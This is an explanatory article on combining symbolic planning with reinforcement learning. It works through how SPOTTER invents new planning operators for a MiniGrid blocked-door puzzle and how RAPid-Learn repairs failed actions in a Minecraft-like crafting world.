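# Learning new planning operators by reinforcement learning when a symbolic plan fails

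## What does a symbolic planner know, and how can its plans fail?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions before carrying any out. A symbolic planner uses a model, usually written by hand, that consists of true-or-false statements about the world and a short description of what each available action requires and changes. Given a starting state and a goal, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The approach goes back to a robot problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970), and many planners still use a version of its format.

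A symbolic planner can use one handwritten model for any number of goals, which is the main attraction of planning, but it can't do anything the model leaves out. Reinforcement learning needs no handwritten model, because the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. However, it tends to need many trials, and what it learns for one goal often does not carry over to another. Some hybrid systems plan until planning fails, then switch to reinforcement learning and store what they learn as a new action description that the planner can use from then on.

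### A locked door with a ball in front of it

*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) tested a hybrid system of this kind on a small puzzle that makes a good running example. The puzzle is set in MiniGrid, a simple two-dimensional grid simulator, where a locked door separates two rooms. The agent and a key start at random places in the left-hand room, and the agent has to open the door. In the easy version, nothing blocks the door. In the harder version, a ball is directly in front of it, and the agent must carry the ball away before fetching the key. In a third version, the ball is still there, but the agent has to reach a green square in the far corner of the right-hand room.

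The planner's model of this world contains objects and relations between them, but no grid cells or coordinates. A *predicate* is the general form of a statement, such as blocked(x), together with the test that decides when it is true. Replacing its variables with particular objects gives a *fluent*, a statement whose truth can change as the agent acts, such as blocked(door) or holding(agent, key). An assignment of true or false to every fluent describes a state. A partial assignment covers only some of the fluents and can describe a goal, or a state about which the planner has incomplete information. The puzzle's goal is a partial assignment that only requires open(door) to be true.

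A *detector* is a function that takes the simulator's raw state (where the agent stands, which way it faces, and what each cell contains) and returns the fluents that hold in that state. Designers usually fix the predicates and the detector in advance, but the system in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) learns new predicates along with new actions.

An *operator* is the planner's description of an action, and it consists of preconditions and effects. Here is the gridworld operator for unlocking a door, in slightly simplified notation:

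```
usekey(?agent, ?key, ?door)
  preconditions:  nexttofacing(?agent, ?door)
                  holding(?agent, ?key)
                  locked(?door)
  effects:        open(?door)
                  not closed(?door)
                  not locked(?door)
```

The names with question marks are variables, which makes this a *lifted* operator, meaning that one description covers every agent, key and door. The operator doesn't require the key to fit the lock. This does no harm in a world with one key and one door, but in a larger world the planner could choose a key that doesn't fit.

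A *plan* is a sequence of operators in which each operator's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal holds at the end. For the easy puzzle, the planner finds a four-step plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, use the key. The ball rules out the third step because the operator for going to a door requires "not blocked", and no operator in the model has "not blocked" as an effect. The agent can't skip this step because it must face the door to use the key.

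### What happens to everything an operator does not list

The planner finds no plan for moving the ball, even though the agent has operators for picking things up and putting them down. The reason lies in what happens to the fluents that an operator does not list.

Someone has to add a rule before classical logic can conclude that the agent still holds the key after usekey opens the door. The *frame problem* is how to represent the effects of actions without also spelling out all their obvious non-effects. Nilsson and Fikes recount that in an earlier system by Cordell Green, designers had to supply special axioms for the relations that each action does not change, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. The program might then have to prove after every move that a given box was still where it had been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*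 puts the number of axioms at almost M × N for M actions and N properties. The gridworld model has ten predicates and about as many operators, so it would need something like a hundred axioms to cover a world with one key, one door and one ball.

Nilsson and Fikes replaced the axioms with the convention that an operator's description lists the relations the action affects, and every other relation stays the same. Most actions leave most things unchanged, so the convention is usually right, and it saves a lot of computation because the program updates only the listed entries. But it has exceptions. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of the cup's location. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the record of the spoon's location is now wrong.

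A *closed-world operator* follows this convention: every fluent that its effects do not list keeps its old value. An *open-world operator* makes a weaker promise. It comes with a third list, of *static fluents*, which the designer declares unchanged, and any fluent that is neither an effect nor static has an unknown value afterwards. (STRIPS already had a trace of this idea, since its "delete list" held statements that the planner could no longer guarantee, whether or not they had become false.)

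Sarathy and colleagues state the rule for the next state as follows. Let σ be the known part of the current state, eff(o) the effects of operator o, and static(o) its static fluents. Then

δ(σ, o) = eff(o) ∪ restrict(σ, static(o))

where restrict(σ, X) keeps the values that σ gives to the fluents in X and drops the rest. The new state therefore contains the listed effects, the old values of the static fluents, and nothing more. For a closed-world operator, static(o) is simply every fluent in the full set F that the effects do not mention:

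δ(σ, o) = eff(o) ∪ restrict(σ, F ∖ fluents of eff(o))

On both readings the planner may apply an operator only where all its preconditions are among the known facts, pre(o) ⊆ σ, so an unknown fluent never satisfies a precondition. Applied to usekey, with the agent at an unobstructed door and the key in its hand, the two readings give different results:

| Fluent | Before | After, closed-world | After, open-world with no static fluents |
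|---|---|---|---|
| open(door) | false | true | true |
| locked(door) | true | false | false |
| holding(agent, key) | true | true | unknown |
| nexttofacing(agent, door) | true | true | unknown |
| blocked(door) | false | false | unknown |

Nearly all the handwritten operators in the gridworld are closed-world. The main exception is the operator for putting an object down. The model does not represent positions, so it cannot predict whether a ball will land in front of a door. The designers therefore marked blocked(x) as unknown after every put-down action.

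The planner can chain "go to the ball" with "pick up the ball", but the pick-up operator lists no change to blocked(door), so by default the door still counts as blocked while the agent holds the ball. Putting the ball down then changes blocked(door) from true to unknown, but going to the door requires it to be false, so the plan fails. Carrying the ball into a corner would solve the agent's problem, but no sequence of operators in the model guarantees that result. The operators that SPOTTER learns are open-world and have no static fluents, which matters a good deal for side effects.

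### From operators to movement

An operator only describes an action, so the agent needs a separate program to carry it out. Nilsson and Fikes already distinguished an operator, which the planner applies to its model, from the routine that makes the robot act. In the gridworld, each handwritten operator comes with a handwritten program that steers the agent from cell to cell. Reinforcement learning can produce such a program where nobody has written one.

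The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each transition. In the puzzle, a state is a complete arrangement of the grid, and the actions are small ones such as stepping forward, turning left or picking something up. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of

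r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the *discount factor*, a number above 0 and at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Sarathy and colleagues used γ = 0.99. At that setting, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth action is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, at the outset.

Their agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then adjusts the estimate:

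q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent observed and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, the first time an action ends an episode with a reward of 1, its estimate rises to 0.1, and the second time to 0.19. Because each update includes the best estimate for the next state, value gradually spreads back from the reward to the actions that led to it. To keep exploring, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

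A policy specifies which actions to take, but not where a behaviour may begin or when it should end. The standard construct in reinforcement learning that specifies all three is the *option*, which combines a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping rule. An *executor*, the program or learned policy that carries out an operator, is an option whose policy and stopping rule may also depend on the state in which it started.

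Whether an executor has to keep track of its starting state depends on how the operator is read. Sarathy and colleagues call an executor accurate if it can start wherever the operator's preconditions hold and stops exactly when the effects hold and every static fluent has its starting value. If the operator is closed-world, almost every fluent is static, so the executor has to remember the starting state and finish with those fluents unchanged. If the operator has no static fluents, the executor only has to bring about the effects, and an ordinary option is enough.

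### Solvable by acting, but not by planning

Sarathy and colleagues combine these pieces into an *integrated planning task*, ⟨T, M, d, e⟩. T is the planning problem, with its fluents, operators, initial state and goal. M is the Markov decision process, d is the detector, and e is the function that assigns an executor to each operator. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) and *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) later used the same four parts.

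An integrated planning task is *solvable* if some executor can take the agent from every possible starting state to the goal in finite time, whether or not the planner has any description of how. It is *plannable* if sequences of the existing operators can do the same. A *stretch* integrated planning task, named after the stretch goals of business management, is solvable but not plannable. The blocked door is an example, because a suitable series of steps, turns and pick-ups would open it but the model contains no plan for doing so. Solving a stretch task here means adding operators, each with its executor, until the task becomes plannable. The agent only has to learn to reach a *plannable state*, one from which the existing planner can do the rest. In the blocked-door task, any state with the ball out of the way and the key within reach is plannable.

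The definition takes the standpoint of someone who already knows that a solution exists. The agent knows only that its search found no plan, and the search would also fail if the door were welded shut.

In Lorang and colleagues' 2025 version of the stretch task, the planning problem stays the same but the environment gains new states or new dynamics. They call an unforeseen change of this kind a *novelty*. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, add that whether something is novel depends on what a particular agent remembers or can work out. In the earlier 2021 version of the stretch task, the designer forgot an operator, whereas in the 2025 version the model may once have been correct but the environment has since changed. The 2025 version is broader, because a change in the environment can also break an operator that used to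 work.

### No plan, a broken step, an unlisted change

In the blocked-door puzzle, planning fails before the agent moves because the model contains no plan. A missing operator is only one possible cause. In *Learning by Experimentation*, Gil (1994) classified how gaps in a model affect a planner, and found that planning also fails this way when an operator lacks an effect the planner needs or when the description of the current state lacks a fact. For example, if the model does not record whether a door is locked, a planner whose "open" operator requires an unlocked door cannot plan to open it.

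A plan can also fail during execution because a step does not produce its expected effects. If the gridworld contains a second key that does not fit the door, usekey will sometimes leave the door locked. Gil gives the example of a door-opening operator that lacks the precondition "unlocked". It works on every unlocked door, so the fault can go unnoticed for a long time, and the planner cannot predict whether the action will succeed. A novelty can also make a step fail. Lorang and colleagues describe a robot that could reach a table until somebody closed a door on the way.

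An *impasse* occurs when the planner finds no plan or when a step of the plan fails to produce its expected effects. In the hybrid systems, an impasse starts the learning.

The remaining possibility, which is easier to overlook, is that every step produces its listed effects and the agent reaches its goal, but something also changes that the model does not mention. Gil gives the example of an operator for putting an object down next to another one, whose description omits the effect "no longer holding the object". After the action, the planner's model still has the object in the robot's hand. The error is discovered only if a later step depends on it, or if the system monitors more than the effects it expects. Gil thought it highly impractical to monitor every known fact continuously in a real domain. Unlisted changes are not always harmful. In another of Gil's examples, putting a key down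 also leaves it next to a certain box, which was the robot's next goal, so the planner can drop a step.

Such a change does not trigger learning in the hybrid systems because of how they check their progress. SPOTTER compares the detected state with the preconditions of the next operator after each step, and with the goal after the last step. Muhammad and colleagues count an action as successful if the facts it predicted are among the facts observed. If some other fluent has changed and no unfamiliar object is involved, their agent only updates its knowledge base. The system of Lorang and colleagues starts learning only when the execution of an operator returns a failure. A change made by a learned behaviour is a *side effect* if neither the operator's effects nor the goal requires it. Even a system that checks every fluent can miss some changes. The gridworld model does not represent positions,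 for example, so the ball can end up in one corner or another without any difference in the symbolic state.

### Early systems that learned by experiment

Researchers were repairing planning models long before anyone combined them with reinforcement learning. Shen and Simon (1989), in *Rule Creation and Rule Learning Through Environmental Exploration*, introduced LIVE, a program that acts on its environment, turns the changes it observes into rules much like STRIPS operators, and refines a rule when its prediction fails. Shen (1993), in *Discovery as Autonomous Learning from the Environment*, described LIVE working on a variant of the Tower of Hanoi with three balls and three plates. LIVE started with the actions PICK and PUT but no rules about what they do. It picked up the smallest ball, detected that the ball was no longer on the plate but in its hand, and generalized this change into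 a rule.

LIVE's first rules were far too general. When it put the middle-sized ball on a plate that held the smallest one, the ball ended up on the table, contrary to the prediction. The program compared this case with an earlier success and split the rule into one for empty plates and one for occupied plates. The new rules were too strict, because three balls can never share a plate if each needs an empty one. The planner could find no plan, so LIVE experimented by putting a ball on a plate that already held a larger one. This worked, and LIVE added size to its rules. In general, LIVE explored when no chain of rules led to the goal, and revised a rule when a prediction failed.

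Gil's program, EXPO, started from an incomplete model. To test it, Gil took a complete model of a robot domain with 14 rules and deleted preconditions at random. With 20 percent of the preconditions missing, EXPO could carry out its plans for every test problem after training on 40 other problems, even though it had not recovered everything Gil had removed. With half of them missing, very few of the plans worked in one run, because the training problems had never required the knowledge that the test problems needed. Learning one more precondition from the test problems fixed this.

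EXPO could even handle an unlisted change once it noticed one. If a fluent had an unexpected value, EXPO considered every operator it had executed since last checking that fluent a possible cause. It then repeated those operators while monitoring the fluent. The hybrid systems described above react only to an impasse and have no similar method.

Some of this early work went beyond repairing existing descriptions. LIVE built its rules from scratch, and Gil, in *Learning New Planning Operators by Exploration and Experimentation*, proposed ways to draft new operators when the planner is stuck. If a plan calls for a high-helix drill bit and the workshop has none, the system drafts an operator for drilling with a twist bit and tries it out (in that paper Gil still simulated the experiments by hand). But the actions themselves, such as PICK, PUT and drilling, already worked. As Sarathy and colleagues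 point out, the older systems could come up with new operators but not with the executors to carry them out. An agent in front of the blocked door has neither an operator for moving the ball aside nor a program that does it.

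## How can an agent invent an operator it was never given?

A new operator for moving the ball needs effects, preconditions and an executor. SPOTTER ("Synthesizing Planning Operators through Targeted Exploration and Reinforcement") starts with the effects, which it derives from a plan that becomes possible once the ball is out of the way. It then trains a policy to bring those effects about. Finally, it works out where the policy succeeds, which gives the preconditions. Sarathy and colleagues give the agent its planning model, the handwritten programs that carry out the existing operators, and the small actions of the simulator, but no demonstrations and no hint about which operator is missing.

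### Exploring until planning works again

At the start of an episode, the planner searches forward from the detected state. It tries every applicable operator, then every operator that applies in the resulting states, and so on. With the ball in front of the door, this search ends without a plan. SPOTTER records the states the search visited, because the agent can reach them by planning and a new operator must start in one of them.

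The agent then switches to small actions, which an exploration learner chooses by Q-learning. The reward is 1 for reaching a state from which the planner can find a plan, and 0 otherwise. The agent moves more or less at random at first because it has not yet received any reward. After each action, SPOTTER checks whether the detected state matches one from which it already has a plan. If it doesn't, the planner searches again from the new state.

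Eventually the agent happens to pick up the ball and drop it in another cell. Picking it up is not enough, because the agent can't take the key while its hands are full, and the operator for putting things down leaves blocked(door) unknown. Once the ball is in the other cell, the detector reports that the door is clear, so the planner no longer has to predict this. The search now finds the familiar four steps: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, use the key.

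Now the agent stops exploring and finishes the puzzle by planning. But it reached this point by luck, and in the next episode the ball will be in front of the door again. To avoid relying on luck, the agent needs a description of what it achieved.

### Working backwards from the goal

The detected state at the moment of success contains far too much to serve as that description. It records what the agent is facing, which pieces of wall are in the same room, and many other facts that the plan does not need. *Regression* removes them. Given a partial state σ that must hold after an operator o, it computes the least that must hold beforehand:

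δ⁻¹(σ, o) = pre(o) ∪ (σ ∖ eff(o))

To regress σ through an operator o, the planner removes the operator's effects from σ and adds its preconditions. Any fluent left over in σ ∖ eff(o) must be static for o, since otherwise it might not hold after the step. For example, the planner could not regress "not blocked" through putting something down.

The goal of the puzzle is {open(door)}, and the last step of the plan is usekey. Its effects include open(door), so nothing of the goal is left over. Adding the operator's preconditions gives

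{nexttofacing(agent, door), holding(agent, key), locked(door)}

If these three fluents hold, one more step opens the door. SPOTTER repeats the calculation for the other steps, from last to first. With the operators that Sarathy and colleagues publish, it goes as follows (obstructed(agent) means that something is directly in front of the agent):

| Step | What must hold before it for the rest of the plan to work |
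|---|---|
| Use the key | nexttofacing(agent, door), holding(agent, key), locked(door) |
| Go to the door | holding(agent, key), locked(door), inroom(agent, door), not blocked(door), not obstructed(agent) |
| Pick up the key | nexttofacing(agent, key), handsfree(agent), not holding(agent, key), locked(door), inroom(agent, door), not blocked(door) |
| Go to the key | nexttofacing(agent, ball), handsfree(agent), not holding(agent, key), inroom(agent, key), inroom(agent, door), locked(door), not blocked(door) |

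The last row is the subgoal that Sarathy and colleagues report for the puzzle. Every row is a plannable state, which SPOTTER treats as the possible effects of a new operator.

Two of the seven fluents in the last row look odd as effects of moving a ball. The door was locked all along, so locked(door) is not a change. It has to be on the list because SPOTTER's new operators have no static fluents, so their effects must include everything that the remaining steps rely on. (What this means for side effects is a question for later.)

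The other oddity is nexttofacing(agent, ball), which opening the door does not require. It appears because the model has several versions of the operator for going to an object, and the version used when another object is in front of the agent includes that other object in its preconditions. The agent had just dropped the ball and was still facing it, so the plan used that version. The new operator therefore means something like "move the ball out of the way and end up facing it".

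### One learner for each subgoal

SPOTTER creates a separate Q-learner for each subgoal. A subgoal learner receives a reward of 1 when the detected state satisfies its subgoal, and 0 at every other step. During exploration, the exploration learner picks the agent's actions, and all the subgoal learners train on the resulting experience. Q-learning allows this because its update uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, whichever action the agent takes next.

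In the published algorithm, a new learner immediately trains on the action that led to its creation, which in the puzzle is dropping the ball. The learners persist across episodes. As the agent stumbles on the solution again, value spreads back from dropping the ball to turning away from the door while holding it, then to picking it up, then to walking towards it.

Nearly all the reward in this puzzle should go to the learner for the seven-fluent subgoal. Exploration ends as soon as planning works, which happens when the agent drops the ball in a harmless place and is facing it with empty hands. That is too early for the other three subgoals, which also need the key in the agent's hand or directly in front of it, so their learners receive almost no reward. (The agent may well pick up the key while it explores, but it has to put the key down again before it can move the ball.)

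Once a learner is good enough, its policy becomes the executor of a new operator. The executor can start wherever the operator's preconditions hold. It always takes the action with the highest estimated value and stops when the subgoal holds. SPOTTER defines no other stopping rule, such as a time limit.

### Finding the preconditions

The new operator's preconditions must describe states from which the learned policy reliably reaches the subgoal. They must also cover at least one state that the planner can reach with its existing operators, or no plan could use the new operator.

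SPOTTER starts from the states it recorded during the forward search. For each one, it averages the learned values of all matching simulator states. A state's learned value is an estimate of the discounted reward from that state onward. If the average exceeds a threshold, which Sarathy and colleagues set at 0.9, the recorded state becomes a candidate set of preconditions.

SPOTTER then makes the candidates more general. It compares a candidate with a fluent state that the learner has visited and keeps only the fluents on which the two agree. The resulting shorter list covers more states. If the average value of these states is still above 0.9, the shorter list also becomes a candidate, and SPOTTER then intersects it with other visited states.

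Suppose two states differ only in that the agent faces the ball in one and the key in the other. Their intersection drops nexttofacing(agent, ball) and nexttofacing(agent, key), because each is true in only one state. It keeps "not nexttofacing(agent, door)", because the agent faces the door in neither. Removing that fluent requires a third state in which the agent faces the door and from which the policy also does well. The model contains such a fluent for every object the agent can face, so the intersection shrinks slowly.

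The procedure can stop at any time. If it stops immediately, it returns nearly complete descriptions of reachable states. Running it longer can shorten them.

### A published operator with 145 preconditions

In a supplement to their paper, Sarathy and colleagues print one of the operators that SPOTTER discovered. Its effects are the seven fluents of the subgoal. Here is a small part of its preconditions, in the notation used above:

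```
preconditions:  holding(agent, key)
                obstructed(agent)
                nexttofacing(agent, obj0015)
                locked(door)
                inroom(agent, ball)
                inroom(agent, obj0000)
                inroom(agent, obj0001)
                ...
                not handsfree(agent)
                not nexttofacing(agent, ball)
                not nexttofacing(agent, obj0000)
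                not inroom(agent, obj0032)
                ...
effects:        nexttofacing(agent, ball)
                handsfree(agent)
                inroom(agent, key)
                inroom(agent, door)
                locked(door)
                not holding(agent, key)
                not blocked(door)
```

The full list has 145 preconditions, and 128 of them are about 64 numbered objects, presumably pieces of wall or floor. They specify which of these objects share a room with the agent, and that the agent is facing number 15 and none of the others. Hardly any of this matters for moving a ball. The only predicate missing from the preconditions is `blocked`, although the operator is meant to unblock the door. The list looks like a nearly complete description of a single reachable state, which is what the procedure returns when it has generalized little.

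The operator also starts with the agent holding the key and ends with the agent no longer holding it. A plan using this operator would have the agent fetch the key and walk to object 15. The learned policy would then take over, and the agent would have to put the key down, move the ball, and fetch the key again. The plan is clumsy but valid, because the new operator has to apply in some reachable state, and the method doesn't require that state to be a sensible place to start.

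Unlike the handwritten operators, this one names particular objects where a lifted operator would have variables, so it does not apply to a second ball or another door.

### More experience gives shorter lists

SPOTTER normally adds an operator to the model as soon as it passes the threshold. To see the effect of waiting, Sarathy and colleagues ran SPOTTER on the blocked door for 50,000 episodes without adding any operators, and every 50 episodes they logged the operators it had found. They left out any operator whose preconditions were just more specific versions of ones already logged.

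A single subgoal learner produced 9,049 operators by episode 29,500 and none after that. They all had the same effects and underlying policy, and differed only in their preconditions.

The lists of preconditions shrank unevenly. After the first workable list appeared, many more followed quickly as the values of more states rose above the threshold. Shortly after 10,000 episodes this slowed down, because any more general list would have covered states that the agent had rarely visited and whose values were still low. For a while, the new operators had longer lists than the existing ones, and each covered some states that the others missed. Once enough of the rare states had been through training, a second wave of operators followed, which eventually included more general ones than the first.

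Sarathy and colleagues say that one operator *dominates* another if its preconditions are a strict subset of the other's, so that it applies in every state where the other does and in additional states. By episode 30,000, almost all of the 9,049 operators were dominated by others, and nearly all of the undominated ones came from the last few thousand episodes. They conclude that running SPOTTER for longer before adding operators yields "strictly better (more general)" ones.

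### What an average can hide

More general is only strictly better if the operator still works everywhere it applies, and the acceptance rule does not check this. It compares an average with 0.9. Suppose a set of preconditions covers 20 simulator states. From 19 of them the policy reaches the subgoal in five actions, which gives each a value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. From the remaining state the policy never gets there, so its value is 0. The average is

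(19 × 0.96 + 1 × 0) / 20 = 18.24 / 20 = 0.912

This is above the threshold, so SPOTTER accepts the operator even though it always fails from one of the states it covers. No state can have a value above 1 here, so SPOTTER can accept an operator with such states as long as they make up less than a tenth of the total.

Generalizing can make this worse. A more specific list that covered only the 19 good states would have an average of 0.96 and no failures. But the list that covers all 20 also passes, and it dominates the specific one, so it counts as an improvement by the standard of the long experiment. The average also gives every state the same weight, however often the agent visits it. If most episodes begin in the bad state, the operator will fail most of the time.

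This kind of failure could be hard to recover from. The puzzles are deterministic and the executor always takes the action with the highest estimate, so an agent that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same loop. The executor stops only when the subgoal holds, and SPOTTER checks the state against the plan only after an executor has stopped. Unless the implementation adds a time limit, the loop would continue indefinitely.

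SPOTTER's operators may still have worked in practice, but Sarathy and colleagues do not report how often the learned policy succeeds from each state an operator covers. A stricter rule would require every covered state to pass the threshold, which is reasonable in a deterministic world. Generalization would then be slower, because a single rarely visited state could block a shorter list of preconditions.

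### Why the threshold favours short behaviours

The threshold is also sensitive to how long a behaviour takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that reaches its subgoal without fail on the nth action has a value of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ at the start:

| Actions needed | Value of a policy that never fails |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.961 |
| 11 | 0.904 |
| 12 | 0.895 |
| 30 | 0.747 |

Even a fully reliable behaviour passes only if it takes eleven actions or fewer. An operator that covers several states can include some that are further away if others are close enough to bring the average up. But a skill that takes 30 actions from every state would never become an operator, while the unreliable operator in the previous example would, because its average is 0.912.

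A preference for short behaviours does little harm in the blocked-door task, and it may even help. An agent already facing the ball can pick it up, turn and drop it in three actions, and the planner already has an operator for walking up to the ball. The preference therefore leaves the walking to the planner. If the missing skill took many actions, the designer would have to change the discount factor or the threshold. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would allow behaviours of up to 106 actions at the same threshold.

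The amount of practice also matters because the rule uses learned estimates, which start low. With a learning rate of 0.1 and initial estimates of zero, an action that leads straight to the reward has an estimate of 1 − 0.9ᵏ after k tries, which first exceeds 0.9 on the 22nd try. A value below 0.9 can therefore mean that the policy sometimes fails, that it takes a long time to reach the reward, or that the agent has not tried it often enough. The rule treats all three cases the same way. Later systems, including *RAPid-Learn* and the one by Lorang and colleagues, judge a policy by how often it succeeds.

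### Reusing the operator for a different goal

In the main experiment, SPOTTER attempts the three puzzles in order: the unblocked door, the blocked door, and the blocked door with a green square to reach on the other side. Sarathy and colleagues ran the sequence ten times, with 10,000 episodes for the first puzzle, 20,000 for the second and 10,000 for the third. The agent could keep what it learned in the second puzzle and use it in the third.

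In the first puzzle, planning alone was enough from almost every starting position. In the second, the agent learned an operator for moving the ball, after which it could solve the puzzle by planning. In the third, it used that operator straight away. Its performance did not drop when the goal changed, and it never went back to exploring or to looking for preconditions. (It also collected more reward over the three puzzles than the Q-learning baselines, though with enough training these catch up.)

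A Q-table for opening the door has no values for reaching a green square, but the planner can use the ball-moving operator in any plan that needs its effects.

The third puzzle, however, was a fairly easy test of whether the agent could reuse the new operator. It changed the goal but not the rooms. The agent still had to open the same locked door to reach the square, so the new operator fit into the plan at the same place as before. The researchers also arranged the puzzles so that the second would teach something useful for the third, and they name automatic sequencing of tasks as future work. The result shows that a learned operator can serve a second goal beyond the same obstacle. A harder test would have been a goal that required the agent to move the ball for some other reason, such as to put it in a particular place.

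### Where the method stops working

A learned operator does not carry over to a different room. Sarathy and colleagues note that the operator from the second puzzle "could not possibly be applied" in the third if the door moved up or down by a single cell. This is because each learner stores its estimates in a table with separate entries for every complete arrangement of the grid. If the left-hand room had 16 free cells, the agent, the key and the ball could occupy them in 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways. The agent could also face in four directions, which makes 13,440 arrangements before it has picked anything up. Moving the door changes all of them, so the table has no entries for the new arrangements.

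The operator's symbolic preconditions contain no coordinates, so they can still hold after the door has moved. The planner would then keep choosing an operator that the agent could no longer carry out.

Replacing the table with a neural network could let the agent apply what it has learned to similar states, but the procedure for finding preconditions enumerates the states in the table, and Sarathy and colleagues say this clearly would not work with deep reinforcement learning. *RAPid-Learn*, by most of the same authors, does use a neural network. It stores the learned policy as an executor for the operator that failed, and leaves turning the policy into a new operator to future work, calling it "non-trivial". The SPOTTER paper suggests that ideally the agent might learn short programs, which could work in any layout.

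The puzzles are also deterministic. When the same action can have different results, it is hard to write operators with guaranteed effects, and Sarathy and colleagues say SPOTTER would then need better ways to judge how reliable an operator is. An average value of 0.9 could come from a policy that succeeds nine times out of ten from every state, or from one that always succeeds from most states and never from the rest. A planner should treat these differently, since in the second case the agent could avoid the bad states.

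SPOTTER also depends on the agent reaching a plannable state by accident at least once. In a small room with one ball, this will happen eventually. *RAPid-Learn* criticizes SPOTTER for not using its planning knowledge during exploration, and *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on such accidental discovery scales poorly to robots with continuous movements, which are unlikely to reach a plannable state by chance. However, Sarathy and colleagues point out that SPOTTER could use any method to choose its exploratory actions, including the symbolic experiments of earlier systems such as Gil's.

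SPOTTER also assumes that its existing operators are more or less correct. If the lock jammed and usekey stopped working, the agent would detect that the door had not opened and start to explore. But the faulty operator would still be in the model, so after the first exploratory step the planner would probably find a plan that used the same key in the same lock. SPOTTER would then treat the new state as plannable, stop exploring, and try the key again.

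## What happens when an existing operator stops working?

When a lock jams, the planner's operator for opening the door still specifies the intended effect, but its executor no longer achieves it. An agent can *repair the executor* by learning another behaviour for the same step, leaving the planner's description unchanged, or it can *add an operator* with its own preconditions and effects. The planner reasons only about operators, so a repair changes only how its plans are executed, while an added operator can lead to new plans.

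SPOTTER adds operators because its puzzle has no plan. In *RAPid-Learn*, the planner always finds a plan, but one of the steps then fails.

### A tree that needs an axe

The agent in *RAPid-Learn* has to build a pogo stick in a 12-by-12 gridworld modelled on Minecraft. It breaks trees into logs, turns the logs into planks and the planks into sticks, taps a tree for rubber, and assembles the parts at a crafting table. The operator for breaking a tree looks like this, slightly shortened:

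```
break
  preconditions:  facing(tree_log)
                  not floating(tree_log)
  effects:        facing(air)
                  not facing(tree_log)
                  one more tree_log in the inventory
```

The researchers then change the rules so that a tree breaks only if the agent is holding an axe. The model doesn't include axes, so the planner produces its usual plan, and the first attempt to break a tree yields no log. The agent compares the operator's expected effects with the detected state, finds that the log is missing, and treats this as an impasse.

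If the agent has already learned another executor for `break`, it runs that one. Otherwise it starts training. In every training episode it plans from the starting arrangement, carries out the plan up to the failed step, and then lets the learner choose the actions. The learner therefore practises in the situations where it will be needed, and it doesn't have to relearn the earlier steps. This requires a world that the agent can restart repeatedly.

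The learner is a small neural network. Its inputs describe the nearest object of each kind in eight directions, the inventory and the selected item. These inputs contain no coordinates, so the policy, unlike SPOTTER's table, can still work when the tree is somewhere else.

### Where the repair may end

The agent could reasonably stop once it has a log in its inventory, since `break` should have produced one, but it may not need the log. In another experiment, trees can't be broken, but a new action scrapes planks directly off them. The plan only needed the log to make planks, so an agent that already has planks can skip a step.

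*RAPid-Learn* accepts both outcomes. Let f be the failed operator and d(s) the fluents detected in simulator state s. The state is an acceptable place to end the repair if

d(s) ⊇ eff(f), or d(s) ⊇ eff(o) for every later operator o in the plan with pre(o) ⊇ eff(f)

In words, either the failed step's effects hold, or the effects of the steps that depended on it do. The agent then checks whether the planner can find a plan from that state to the goal, because it may have wasted something on the way. If it has turned too much wood into sticks, for example, there may not be enough left for the pogo stick. The reward depends on both tests:

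| State reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Acceptable end state, and a plan to the goal exists | +1000 |
| Acceptable end state, but no plan to the goal exists | −350 |
| Any other state | −1 |

An episode lasts at most 300 steps, so an agent that runs out of time loses 300 points. Reaching a dead end carries a larger penalty, which teaches the agent to avoid dead ends. But this penalty applies only to damage that blocks the current goal. An agent that cuts down an extra tree loses only the points for the steps it takes, as long as enough wood remains.

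The first test also avoids SPOTTER's problem with a jammed lock, because finding a plan earns no reward while the door stays shut. The second test is weaker because it relies on the old model, so the planner can find a plan whose later steps no longer work either. In one experiment, repairing one step broke the next.

Training ends when the agent has succeeded in 96 of the last 100 episodes with an average reward of at least 900. A policy that never fails can therefore take about 100 actions per episode and still meet this threshold, while SPOTTER's threshold allows eleven. In tests on five changes to the world, the repaired agents succeeded in 84 to 99 percent of episodes, depending on the change and the exploration method.

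### Using old knowledge to explore

*RAPid-Learn* has two ways of steering exploration, and both assume that whatever is new in the world has caused the failure.

The first is a simple curriculum. At the start of each episode, with a probability that falls from 0.3 to 0.05 during training, the planner takes the agent to a randomly chosen new object, such as the axe. The learner begins exploring from there and also receives the experience from the walk.

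The second makes the agent favour certain actions when it explores, namely any new actions and the operator that failed. (The failed operator may still be useful. `break` works perfectly well once the agent has the axe in its hand.) One version raises the probability of all these actions by the same rule. The other adjusts the score of each action a by

± c √(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of steps so far and N(a) is how often the agent has tried the action. Favoured actions get the plus sign and all others the minus sign. The adjustment is largest for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it helps neglected new actions the most, but it also holds back neglected old ones the most. With the published setting of c = 0.0005, the effect on any single choice is small.

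The learner can also use the planner's operator for approaching an object as a single action. In a task where the crafting table is on fire and the agent has to fetch water, an agent that explored at random never learned a working policy without this operator. An agent with guided exploration learned one even without it.

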